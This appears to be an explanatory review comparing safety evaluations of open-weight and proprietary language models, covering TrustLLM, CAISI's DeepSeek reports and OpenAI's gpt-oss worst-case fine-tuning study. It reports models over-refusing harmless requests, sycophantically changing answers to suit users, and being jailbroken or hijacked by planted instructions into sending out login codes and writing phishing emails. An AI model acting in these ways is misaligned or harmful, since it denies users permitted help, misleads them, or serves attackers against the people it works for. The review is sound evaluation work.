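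The toxicity figure is an average score, not a success rate. An automatic tool rated the models' output from 0 to 1, so 64% doesn't mean that 64% of the answers were toxic. The privacy figure also measures something narrower than its name suggests. The prompt contained people's personal details and then asked for one of them, so a model "failed" by correctly repeating a detail from the prompt. This didn't test whether the model would reveal personal data from its training.

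Mo and colleagues also didn't report results without an attack, so a reader can't tell how many of the failures the attack caused. This matters most for hallucination. The models chose between two answers and picked the invented one 51% of the time on average, about as often as they would have by guessing at random. But the standard deviation between versions was about 36 percentage points, so the models weren't all guessing, and the misleading examples must have fooled some far more often than others.

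The fairness test is the weakest of the eight. It used 100 records, 50 of women who earned more than $50,000 and 50 of men who earned less, and counted every wrong prediction as a success for the attacker. A model that predicted earnings below $50,000 for everyone would be wrong about all the women and right about all the men, so the attack would have a 50% success rate even though the model treated the sexes identically.

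The sample is also small. For a measured rate near 50%, the standard error with 100 items is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of about ±10 points. A model that scored 60% might have a true rate of 50%. With 2,500 items, as in the sycophancy test, the margin would be 2 points. Averaging over 19 models doesn't remove the problem, because they were all tested on the same 100 records.

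The study also can't show whether open-weight models were worse than proprietary ones, because it included no proprietary models and wasn't designed to rank the two groups.

### Size, instruction tuning and safety training

Mo and colleagues drew three conclusions about what makes a model easier to mislead. The first was that the average attack success rate rose with model size in every family that had more than one size. Llama 2 had the highest average of the five families, although it was arguably the strongest at general language tasks.

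This result covers only what they call base models, which have learned to continue text but have had no further training as assistants. Vicuna doesn't really fit that description, because its developers had already fine-tuned it on conversations with ChatGPT. A likely explanation for the result is the one Wang and colleagues gave for GPT-4. The attack relies on the model learning from the examples in its prompt, and more capable models are generally better at that.

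The second conclusion is that instruction tuning makes models more susceptible. Instruction tuning trains a model to do what users ask by fine-tuning it on instructions paired with suitable replies. The instruction-tuned versions of Falcon and Mistral were more susceptible than their base versions.

The third is that safety training lowers susceptibility. The chat versions of MPT and Llama 2 had also been instruction-tuned, but they were less susceptible than their base versions. Meta had put Llama 2's chat models through repeated rounds of safety training with human feedback, and MPT's developers had included training data on helpfulness and harmlessness.

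The second and third conclusions thus rest on a comparison of two model families with two others. The four also differ in their developers, their training data and much else. The pattern fits the explanation, but a proper test would train copies of one base model with and without safety examples and keep everything else the same.

### TrustLLM and the proprietary lead

In early 2024, *TrustLLM*, by Sun, Huang and colleagues, compared open-weight and proprietary models by testing 16 of them on more than 30 datasets. The four proprietary models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 (listed as ChatGPT) and GPT-4, Baidu's ERNIE and Google's PaLM 2. The 12 open-weight models included three sizes of Llama 2 and three of Vicuna. The tests covered truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and machine ethics. Sun and colleagues also counted transparency and accountability as parts of trustworthiness but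 found them too difficult to benchmark.

They concluded that proprietary models generally outperformed most open-weight ones, that a few open-weight models came close, and that Llama 2 was ahead in many tasks. The conference version, *Position* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), repeats these conclusions.

The safety results show roughly how large the lead was. Sun and colleagues sent each model 1,300 jailbreak prompts of 13 kinds, several sets of plain harmful requests, and 200 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. They published a refusal rate for each model, and simple averages of those rates are as follows.

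| Models | Jailbreaks refused | Plain harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 4 proprietary | 81% | 80% | 25% |
| Proprietary without PaLM 2 | 92% | 91% | 21% |
| All 12 open-weight | 73% | 74% | 21% |
| The 3 Llama 2 models | 96% | 95% | 45% |
| The other 9 open-weight | 65% | 67% | 13% |

PaLM 2 should be considered separately because Sun and colleagues removed its safety restrictions, which had been causing many empty answers. Without them, it refused only 49% of jailbreaks, a smaller share than most of the open-weight models refused. Excluding it widens the proprietary models' lead on jailbreaks from 8 percentage points to 19, so the size of the headline result depends heavily on a decision about one model's settings.

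The open-weight models differed from one another much more than they differed as a group from the proprietary models. Baichuan-13B refused 25% of jailbreaks, while Llama 2 70B refused 97%. For anyone choosing a model in 2024, knowing which model it was would have been more informative than knowing whether its weights were public.

The open-weight and proprietary groups were also poorly matched. Ten of the 12 open-weight models had 13 billion parameters or fewer. Wang and colleagues give GPT-3.5's size as 175 billion parameters and describe GPT-4 as significantly larger. Some of the open-weight models came from universities or volunteer projects rather than companies with safety teams. Size, age and the developer's effort could each account for part of the gap, and later studies of many models have tried to separate their effects.

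On some tests the proprietary models had no average lead. Their answers had an average toxicity of 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.22 for the open-weight models, even though the abstract lists toxicity among the areas where most open-weight models lagged significantly. Sun and colleagues measured toxicity only in answers to successful jailbreaks, so a model that was rarely jailbroken could still score badly.

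Another test contained 209 questions with a false assumption, such as that the Atlantic is the largest ocean. On average, proprietary models corrected the error 55% of the time and open-weight models 57%. Scores ranged from 27% (PaLM 2) to 81% (GPT-4) among proprietary models and from 22% (Oasst-12B) to 79% (Llama 2 70B) among open-weight models.

The way Sun and colleagues scored jailbreaks is a further reason for caution. They used a small trained classifier to sort the answers into refusals and non-refusals, and counted every non-refusal as a successful jailbreak. A model would have failed if it responded with a warning and safe advice, or if it misunderstood the request and wrote nonsense.

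### Over-refusal as a price of safety

Llama 2 models refused harmful requests at high rates, but they also refused many harmless ones, such as how to crush an empty soda can or liquidate a business. The 13-billion-parameter model refused 55% of the harmless requests, the 7-billion model 49% and the 70-billion model 32%. (The 49% comes from the paper's detailed results; its text and Huang and colleagues give 57%.) With 200 requests, the margin of error near 50% is about 7 percentage points, so chance may explain the difference between the two smaller models but not the overall tendency to refuse harmless requests.

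Sun and colleagues observe that the most overcautious models were also better at resisting jailbreaks and misuse. They suspect that many models had memorised dangerous-sounding words instead of learning to recognise what a user wanted.

Over-refusal and jailbreak resistance are less closely related than their summary implies. Across the 16 models, the correlation between refusing jailbreaks and refusing harmless requests is only about 0.2, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. Mistral 7B did badly on both, refusing only 59% of jailbreaks but 46% of harmless requests. GPT-4 refused 91% of jailbreaks and 8.5% of harmless requests. The open-weight WizardLM-13B did nearly as well, with 87% and 6%.

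Llama 2's users therefore had to put up with refusals of harmless requests, but models didn't always have to over-refuse to be safe, as DeepSeek's later results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1 also suggest.

Although Llama 2 refused often, its two smaller models did worse than GPT-3.5 on a test of sycophancy. Sun and colleagues told each model that the user preferred one option to another, then asked again with the preference reversed. The two Llama 2 models changed their opinion to suit the user in 57% and 59% of the pairs, compared with 26% for GPT-3.5.

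### A later comparison using retrieved documents

A later survey, *Trustworthiness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), examines similar questions in systems that search a collection of documents and then have a language model answer from the results. Companies often use such systems to let a model answer from their own files. The survey's revised version compares much newer models, 11 open-weight ones from the Qwen3.5 and Ministral 3 families and eight proprietary ones from the GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 and Claude 4.6 generations.

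Each test used 50 items. In the factuality test, Zhou and colleagues replaced the retrieved documents with plausible but false ones, warned the model that the documents might contain errors, and counted the answers that did not repeat the planted falsehood. Five of the open-weight models were base models, and none of the proprietary ones were, so the table below lists those five separately.

| Measure | 5 open-weight base models | 6 open-weight assistant models | 8 proprietary models |
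|---|---|---|---|
| Answers without the planted falsehood | 0–2% | 2–6% | 30–74% |
| Fairness score | 14–38 | 18–46 | 16–26 |
| Necessary reasoning steps included | 29–77% | 77–90% | 64–90% |
| Quality of citations, out of 100 | 11–45 | 60–93 | 79–96 |
| Refusals to give out an email address | 0–6% | 0% | 0–84% |

On factuality, the worst proprietary model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, avoided the falsehood in 30% of its answers, while the best open-weight model did so in 6%. That gap is too large to be explained by the sample size of 50. Any company whose documents might contain false information would have reason to worry about the open-weight models in this test.

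The largest of those models, however, has 27 billion parameters, and the comparison includes none of the big open-weight releases such as GLM-5 or DeepSeek V4 Pro. It compares small open-weight models with leading commercial services, much as TrustLLM did, so it can't show how the best open-weight models would have done.

Zhou and colleagues also report a proprietary lead on transparency, which they measure by how many of the necessary reasoning steps a model writes out. That lead disappears when the base models are excluded. The six open-weight assistant models averaged 82% and the proprietary models 80%. Qwen3.5-27B tied with Claude Opus 4.6 for the highest score, and it cited its sources better than four of the eight proprietary models did. The two groups overlap on fairness.

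Privacy depended mainly on the developer and the version. GPT-5.4 refused 80% of requests for email addresses that appeared in the retrieved documents, while none of the three Gemini models refused more than 2%. Refusing isn't obviously the right answer, because the prompt included no instruction to protect privacy, and an employee who asks a company's assistant for a colleague's address would normally want it.

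### Which findings have held up

The retrieval study confirms the proprietary lead in resisting false documents, at least over small open-weight models, but shows no clear lead on fairness or on explaining an answer. Neither that study nor TrustLLM compared open-weight and proprietary models of the same size and age, so neither could test whether making the weights public itself makes any difference. They also didn't separate the behavior of the proprietary models from the effects of any filters their developers might run around them. TrustLLM came closest by testing PaLM 2 with its restrictions off, but it didn't include a matching run with them on.

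The evidence does not support a general rule that larger models are easier to mislead. Sun and colleagues found no clear relationship between size and safety. The smallest and largest Vicuna models refused 59.6% and 58.5% of jailbreaks, while the middle one refused 78.1%. In the retrieval study, bigger Qwen assistant models cited their sources better, but the models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters each avoided the planted falsehood in only 4% of answers. The original finding concerned base models and one kind of attack. Neither later study repeated that attack, so the finding remains untested on newer models.

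Instruction tuning now seems to have benefits as well as drawbacks. It raised the citation score of Ministral 3's 8-billion-parameter model from 11 to 77, and the tuned models were no more likely than the base models to repeat a planted falsehood. Zhou and colleagues asked their models for accuracy, while Mo and colleagues used examples that encouraged bad answers, so a model that follows instructions well should do better in the first study and worse in the second.

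That would also explain an apparent contradiction between the early studies. Sun and colleagues report that more capable models tended to be more trustworthy, while the two earlier papers found that better models could be easier to mislead. GPT-4's results in DecodingTrust show both patterns.

The most consistent finding is that safety training helps. Llama 2's chat models resisted toxic instructions in the first study, gave in less often than their base versions in the second, and refused nearly all jailbreaks in the third. But the researchers didn't change the weights in any of these early studies, so they didn't measure how much protection would remain after someone fine-tuned a model to remove it.

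## DeepSeek: a government comparison of Chinese and US models

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and by the end of the month several security companies had published tests of how easily people could misuse it. In September, CAISI compared R1 and two later DeepSeek models with four American ones. The headlines were about China and the United States, but readers could easily take the results as evidence about openness too, because all the DeepSeek models were open-weight and three of the four American models were proprietary.

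### The first tests of R1

The US government had no independent analysis of R1 when it came out. Fist testified to the House science committee in 2025 that the initial American reaction relied entirely on DeepSeek's own account of the model's capabilities. Security companies were quicker to test R1's safeguards.

Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania and Robust Intelligence, an AI security firm by then part of Cisco, ran the most informative of these early tests. They used an automatic jailbreaking algorithm to test six models on 50 prompts from HarmBench, according to SecurityWeek. All 50 attacks succeeded against R1. The success rate was 26% for OpenAI's o1 and 36% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals*.

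According to Gizmodo, jailbreaks succeeded on 48 of the 50 prompts (96%) against Meta's Llama 3.1, an American open-weight model. The test shows that R1 and Llama were both much easier to jailbreak than o1, which failed on 13 prompts. It doesn't show that R1 was worse than Llama, because chance could easily account for a difference of two prompts. Fortune (2025) quotes the researchers as writing that R1's result "contrasts starkly with other leading models", but it differed only slightly from Llama's.

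Enkrypt AI, another security company, reported that 45% of its harmful-content tests got past R1's safeguards. In its cybersecurity tests, 78% of attempts produced insecure or malicious code, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. Axios' *DeepSeek's models are easier to manipulate than U.S. counterparts, research finds* (2025) reports that researchers at Palo Alto Networks used basic jailbreaks to get phishing emails, malware and instructions for a Molotov cocktail. The Palo Alto Networks results show that the attacks can work, but they don't include a success rate to compare with other models'.

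Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and Enkrypt all sell protection against attacks like these, so they had a commercial reason to publicise R1's failures. TechRadar's *Experts warn DeepSeek is 11 times more dangerous than other AI chatbots* reports that Enkrypt's chief executive called guardrails and continuous monitoring "essential". Still, the companies' broad finding agrees with DeepSeek's own later tests of R1 without its filter.

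### The government evaluation

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency. It published its evaluation on 30 September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* lists the DeepSeek models as R1, R1-0528 (an updated R1) and V3.1, and the American models as OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4.

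The evaluation used 19 benchmarks, 13 of which measured performance in areas such as software engineering, hacking, science and mathematics. Some were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and federal agencies. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark, but the findings on hijacking, jailbreaks and political content matter more for trustworthiness.

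CAISI ran the models from their weights rather than through the vendors' APIs, according to Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. That can be true only of the open-weight models, because only OpenAI and Anthropic have the weights of the other three. The DeepSeek models therefore ran without the filter that had stopped most jailbreaks in DeepSeek's own tests of R1. CAISI's results apply to a company that installs a DeepSeek model without adding protection. Jailbreaks might have succeeded much less often in DeepSeek's app.

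The main results on trustworthiness follow. The hijacking rates for single attacks and the figures on political topics come from news accounts of the report by Ticong and Daily Security Review (*NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*).

| Test | DeepSeek | American models | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacking, average | R1-0528: 12 times the American rate | GPT-5 and Opus 4 | How often an agent followed planted malicious instructions |
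| Hijacking, stealing login codes | R1: 37% | 4% | Tests in which the agent tried to send out two-factor codes |
| Hijacking, phishing | V3.1: 48% | 0% for the leading model | Hijack attempts in which the agent produced phishing emails |
| Jailbreaking | R1-0528: 94% | 8% | Overtly malicious requests that the model answered when testers used a common jailbreak |
| Political narratives, English | V3.1: 5% | 2–3% | Agreement with misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives |
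| Political narratives, Chinese | V3.1: 12% | 2–3% | The same |

### What the percentages mean

The best-known hijacking figure is a ratio, so readers can't tell from it alone how often the attacks worked. One agent is 12 times as vulnerable as another if attackers hijack them in 12% and 1% of scenarios, or in 96% and 8%. If the figure is a ratio of average rates, the American average was at most about 8%, because 12 times a higher rate would exceed 100%.

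R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, so using it in the comparison favors DeepSeek. The two attacks with published percentages involve the other models, R1 and V3.1. A success rate of 37% or 48% would be alarming for an agent with access to someone's email, although these tests took place in a simulated environment.

A low rate for GPT-5 and Opus 4 doesn't mean that their agents were secure. CAISI later reported on a public contest in which attackers hijacked each of the 13 targeted frontier models at least once.

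When testers used a well-known jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. (The ratio is also about 12, but this is a coincidence, since the two results come from different tests.) The 94% doesn't measure how often R1-0528 would answer such requests without a jailbreak. The 8% doesn't predict how the American models would respond to a new attack, because OpenAI and Anthropic may have trained them to resist this well-known one.

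For the political test, CAISI asked 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations. NIST says the DeepSeek models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. V3.1's results suggest that language matters a good deal, since its rate in English was about twice the American rate, and in Chinese it was at least four times as high. Ticong points out that these tendencies must be in the weights, because CAISI ran the models without DeepSeek's service. A company that hosts V3.1 on its own servers would still get them.

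### Country and openness

The seven models fill only three of the four possible combinations of country and openness.

| | Open-weight | Proprietary |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | R1, R1-0528, V3.1 | None |
| American | gpt-oss | GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Opus 4 |

The 12-fold hijacking figure compares a Chinese open-weight model with two American proprietary ones. The two sides differ in country, openness, developer and general ability, so the ratio can't show which of these differences mattered. The whole evaluation would have had this problem if it hadn't included gpt-oss, an American open-weight model.

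CAISI found that the DeepSeek models helped with most malicious requests when testers used a well-known jailbreaking technique, and that neither gpt-oss nor the proprietary American models did. Ticong puts the American models' compliance at 5% to 12%, a range that may include gpt-oss, while R1-0528 answered nearly all of the requests. Both gpt-oss and R1-0528 are open-weight, so openness can't explain the difference between them.

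The hijacking result is less clear. CAISI found only that gpt-oss "matched or exceeded" the robustness of all the DeepSeek models, so it may have been no better than the best of them. It may also have been well behind GPT-5 and Opus 4. Even if it was, that wouldn't show that openness makes agents easier to hijack, because gpt-oss is also much less capable than GPT-5.

gpt-oss is a good match for the DeepSeek models in ability, which makes it a useful comparison. CAISI published the scores for all of them in December 2025, in its evaluation of another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking. The last row is a simple average of the eight benchmarks in that table.

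| Percentage of tasks solved | gpt-oss | R1-0528 | V3.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking) | 49.5 | 35.5 | 40.0 | 73.5 |
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 42.2 | 36.0 | 36.7 | 65.6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 42.6 | 44.6 | 54.8 | 63.0 |
| GPQA (science) | 71.2 | 81.3 | 79.3 | 86.9 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 72.9 | 73.3 | 77.6 | 91.9 |
| Average of all eight benchmarks | 65 | 66 | 68 | 81 |

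gpt-oss and R1-0528 have almost the same average, though gpt-oss is better at hacking and worse at science. They still differ in country, but also in developer, and the evaluation included only one Chinese company. It can't show whether R1-0528 was easy to jailbreak because of something common to Chinese developers or because of how DeepSeek trained it.

Other tests suggest that the difference comes from training. In the Cisco test, Llama 3.1, an American open-weight model, failed almost as often as R1. In *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), a broad set of safety tests, jailbreaks succeeded 9.6% of the time against DeepSeek-V3.2 and 45.3% of the time against a variant called V3.2-Speciale. Without any attack, the rates were 0.3% and 11.7%. Both models come from the same Chinese developer, which published their weights. These figures aren't comparable with CAISI's 94%, because the prompts and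 attacks were different, but they show that a single safety rating for "DeepSeek" or "Chinese models" could be very misleading.

The good result for gpt-oss also has limits. In a later test by Cisco, attacks on four gpt-oss models succeeded 5 to 8.5 times as often over several turns of conversation as in a single turn. CAISI's comparison also doesn't cover copies that someone has trained not to refuse. OpenAI had examined that possibility separately before release, as *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes.

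### Criticisms of the evaluation

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate advanced Chinese models, and NIST presented the results as a contest. In its announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". Supporters of banning DeepSeek from government devices then cited the evaluation, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025).

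CAISI itself was more cautious. It called the results preliminary, acknowledged known limitations in its measurement methods, and said that including a model did not mean that CAISI endorsed it or that the model was better in general, as MeriTalk reported.

Hartford, one of the harshest critics, calls the evaluation a political hit piece in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. Hartford develops uncensored models and so also has a stake in the argument.

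The choice of comparison models is a weakness. Hartford notes that CAISI left out Llama, Mistral and Falcon, and argues that including them would have shown that open models generally have fewer layers of protection than proprietary ones. Llama's 96% failure rate in the Cisco test supports this. But Hartford doesn't acknowledge that CAISI included gpt-oss as an open-weight comparison, and gives no measurements to support the remark that gpt-oss-120b is "hilariously easy to jailbreak". The proprietary comparison was also narrow, with American models only from OpenAI and Anthropic. MeriTalk points out that xAI's Grok, which has produced misinformation and hateful language, was absent.

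The evaluation also did not cover DeepSeek's newest model, V3.2, which Tom's Hardware noted was released the same week. This is a common problem when testing models that change every few months, and it doesn't suggest bias.

CAISI's political test looked for Chinese Communist Party narratives in all the models but, as Hartford complains, did not look for American political bias in any of them. The results can support the claim that DeepSeek's models repeat more misleading statements about China. Showing that American models are more politically neutral in general would require questions on subjects where an American developer or government might have a preferred answer.

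Hartford also objects to private benchmarks, which outsiders can't repeat. Keeping the questions private prevents developers from preparing for them, but readers have to trust the evaluators, which is harder when the evaluators' government is promoting one side's products.

The essay is right about spying, which much of the public discussion confused. NIST's announcement reports no backdoor in the weights, and a model running on a company's own machine doesn't send conversations to China. Hartford invites readers to confirm this by watching their network traffic. Hijacking, however, can happen wherever the model is running, and a test with no agent and no attacker wouldn't reveal it.

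Despite the tone of the dispute, Hartford agrees that DeepSeek's models are easier to jailbreak than heavily safety-trained American ones, and attributes this to lower spending on safety training. That explanation fits the gpt-oss result better than one based on openness or nationality. Hartford also advises companies to put a separate filter around any model they deploy.

Supporters of restrictions interpret the same evidence differently. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026), an article from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes Chinese safeguards as "consistently weak". Its main example is a DeepSeek model that complied with all of CAISI's requests for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. The article calls for more testing and direct action to weaken China's AI developers. One model's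 result, though strong evidence about that model, is weak support for a judgement about a whole country's industry.

### Later reports on Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI's next two published evaluations of Chinese models left out the tests that had attracted the most attention.

| Evaluation | Published | Capability | Hijacking and jailbreaks | Political narratives | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
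| Three DeepSeek models | 30 September 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Cost, adoption |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 12 December 2025 | Yes | No | Yes | Adoption |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 May 2026 | Yes | No | No | Cost |

Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025. CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. On an enlarged set of political questions, Kimi's answers agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. The Chinese rate was close to that of DeepSeek R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. These percentages can't be compared with the 5% and 12% CAISI had reported for V3.1, because it had changed the questions.

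Someone who tested Kimi K2 Thinking only in English might conclude that it was fairly even-handed on China, but a user writing in Chinese would get noticeably different answers from the same weights. The evaluation does not show whether Kimi K2 Thinking was easier or harder to jailbreak than DeepSeek's models.

The evaluation of V4 Pro covers nine benchmarks in five fields, from hacking to mathematics. CAISI ran the weights on hardware it rented, using DeepSeek's recommended settings. It also reproduced one of the company's published scores to check that a set-up mistake wasn't holding the model back. CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier and performed about as well as GPT-5. DeepSeek had published figures that put it level with models only about two months old.

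CAISI attributes the discrepancy to the choice of benchmarks. On mathematics, V4 Pro came within a few points of GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison. The gap was much larger on tests that were not public. V4 Pro scored 44% against GPT-5.5's 78% on a private programming benchmark, and 46% against 79% on a set of abstract puzzles. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't have picked them to make DeepSeek look bad. The result also strengthens the case for private tests.

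CAISI combined the benchmarks into one score using item response theory, a method from educational testing. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. The probability that a model solves a task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. This lets a hard task count for more than an easy one that every model solves. But the score depends on which tasks are included, and CAISI included only tests of capability. AISI's estimate of five months for the same model came only from short hacking tasks.

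DeepSeek did better on cost in the new evaluation. In September 2025, CAISI had found that GPT-5 mini cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance. It now found that V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American match, on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI made this a key finding, which suggests that it was not only trying to discredit Chinese models.

A company considering V4 Pro could learn from the May evaluation how well the model programmed and what it cost to run, but not whether DeepSeek had fixed the weaknesses CAISI had found in R1-0528. CAISI next published results on hijacking and refusals in July, in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

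## gpt-oss: a developer tests what misuse could make of its model

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI trained copies of it to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, then measured what they could do. Anyone who downloads the weights can change them, and *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* examines how dangerous such changes could make the model. CAISI's comparison with DeepSeek's models left that question open because it tested gpt-oss as OpenAI had released it.

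### Why refusal scores don't limit the risk

When OpenAI tried known jailbreaks on the larger gpt-oss model, at least 97.9% of the answers in each of four categories contained nothing unsafe. The company then trained a copy of the model to comply with harmful requests. The copy refused almost none of them and kept its general abilities.

A model's refusal rate doesn't measure how dangerous the model would be if a determined misuser removed its tendency to refuse. On a set of long-form questions about creating biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the modified copy scored above the approximate expert baseline of 20%. Refusals were also uninformative in hacking, where the released model never refused OpenAI's tasks but still failed the hardest ones.

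The gap in dangerous capabilities between safeguarded and modified models seems to grow with model size. *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, by Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, found this pattern in Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters. A refusal score may therefore be least informative about the strongest models. In a pilot study of terrorist misuse, the Combating Terrorism Center found almost no guardrails on open-weight models that had been modified to remove refusals.

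A developer can test for misuse by building the most harmful version of its model that a capable misuser could plausibly build. If the developer is better at this than any likely misuser, the result is an upper limit on what misuse could achieve. This test is most useful before release, while the developer can still decide to keep the weights private.

### The assumed attacker and the yardsticks

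OpenAI assumed an attacker who had expertise in machine learning, specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. To simulate this attacker, its researchers applied the company's most effective training methods to a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b. They trained one copy only to stop refusing requests, another for biology with access to the web, and a third for hacking. OpenAI has not released any of them.

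The main threshold was "High" capability in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal policy on severe risks. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating known biological threats than they could get without it. OpenAI had judged its closed model o3 to be below High in both biology and hacking. The framework also covers a model's ability to speed up AI research, but the researchers left this out because they thought gpt-oss was far below High in that area.

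OpenAI's researchers compared the modified copies of gpt-oss with o3. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 without refusals. They also compared the copy modified for biology with unmodified versions of three other open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, helped run four further tests.

| Test | Expert baseline | Modified gpt-oss against o3 | Modified gpt-oss against open-weight models |
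|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on biological threats | About 20% | Lower | Within the margin of error of all three |
| Hard-to-find practical knowledge in biology | 80% | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures (ProtocolQA) | 54% | Lower | Slightly above R1-0528 |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures (TroubleshootingBench) | 36.4% | Lower | Significantly above all three |
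| SecureBio's four tests, on average | – | About level | 3–5 points above R1-0528 with web access |
| Professional-level hacking challenges | – | 3 points lower | Not compared |
| Five simulated network attacks, without hints | – | Both 0% | Not compared |

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding web access. On both tests of laboratory errors, the modified copy stayed below the expert baseline even though OpenAI had added training aimed at that weakness. In hacking, the extra training made little difference. The model mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or abandoning promising approaches too soon.

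### The argument for release

OpenAI's reasoning from these results to the release can be set out in five steps.

1. OpenAI can train gpt-oss for harm at least as well as an attacker with the assumed resources.
2. The most dangerous copies it could make scored at or below o3 on nearly every test.
3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High, so the modified gpt-oss is below High too.
4. On most of the biology tests, at least one open-weight model that people could already download scored about as well.
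5. Releasing gpt-oss would therefore add little to what a misuser could already do.

The argument distinguishes between two kinds of risk. Absolute risk is how dangerous the modified model is in itself. Marginal risk is how much danger its release adds to what is already available. A model could be very dangerous and still pose little marginal risk if people could already download an equally dangerous one.

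OpenAI tested marginal risk only in biology. It compared the hacking copy only with o3, so the case for release on hacking depends entirely on absolute risk. That case was fairly strong, because no model in the comparison could complete a simulated network attack unaided.

The biology comparison probably overstates the marginal risk of gpt-oss. OpenAI tested its own model after hostile training and with web access, but most of the other companies' models had neither. Similar training would probably have raised their scores. The researchers say they didn't have the capacity to modify every comparison model, so the study can't show how dangerous the models already in circulation could be made.

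OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High in either field. The researchers say only that their results "contributed to our decision to release the model".

### A baseline that moves

The assessment of marginal risk changed during the study. At first, OpenAI mainly compared gpt-oss with R1-0528, which the modified copy beat by a few points in SecureBio's tests. Then Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out. According to OpenAI, these two models were capable enough that gpt-oss no longer significantly raised the level of biological capability among open-weight models. Their release made it easier to justify releasing gpt-oss, which then became part of the baseline for the next developer.

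Small increases in capability can add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dangerous threshold lies 20 points above the best open-weight model and that each new release scores three points higher than the last. Every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, but the seventh release crosses the threshold. OpenAI's researchers acknowledge this problem and urge developers to consider absolute risk as well. They expect that even small open-weight models may eventually reach High if progress continues. They also call for new ways to prevent harmful fine-tuning and for broader defences against biological and cyber attacks.

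The study is less convincing on why marginal risk should count for so much. One reason it gives for weighting marginal risk more heavily than in OpenAI's earlier releases is that there is no meaningful way to intervene after release. The same fact could equally justify a stricter limit on absolute risk.

Open-weight models have improved a lot since OpenAI's test, at least at programming. In comparisons that Amazon (2026) published when it launched its open-weight model Ergo, Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 77.9% of tasks on DeepSWE, a software benchmark, while OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra solved 71.2%. Astra led on a benchmark of scientific computing tasks, with 67.9% to Kimi's 35.7%. Neither benchmark measures biological risk. But a developer who asked only whether a new model added to what people could already download would now be comparing it with much stronger models than OpenAI did.

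In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel make this their first objection to OpenAI's approach, which they say depends on "a moving target". They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar capability within weeks, without presenting comparable evaluations. Their earlier report, *Beyond the Binary* (2025), describes the wider problem that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

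### Who sets the threshold

Özcan and colleagues also object that OpenAI relied on its own framework and released the model without external oversight. OpenAI did consult SecureBio, METR and the researcher Daniel Kang. It asked outsiders, who had no power to stop the release, to review the study's methods and results, because repeating the training would have taken a great deal of computing power.

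Together they made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. Some of the changes were substantial. METR (2025) reports that an early version of ProtocolQA overestimated the models' performance, and that OpenAI corrected it and retested every model. OpenAI also added training on errors in laboratory procedures, which made the modified copy a more demanding test.

The review was limited, however. OpenAI asked for recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea, and the transcripts it initially received came from a modified version of a different model, o4-mini. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over its published account. METR says this didn't change its conclusions, but at OpenAI's request it removed a reference to differences in how the draft and the published study handled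 thresholds.

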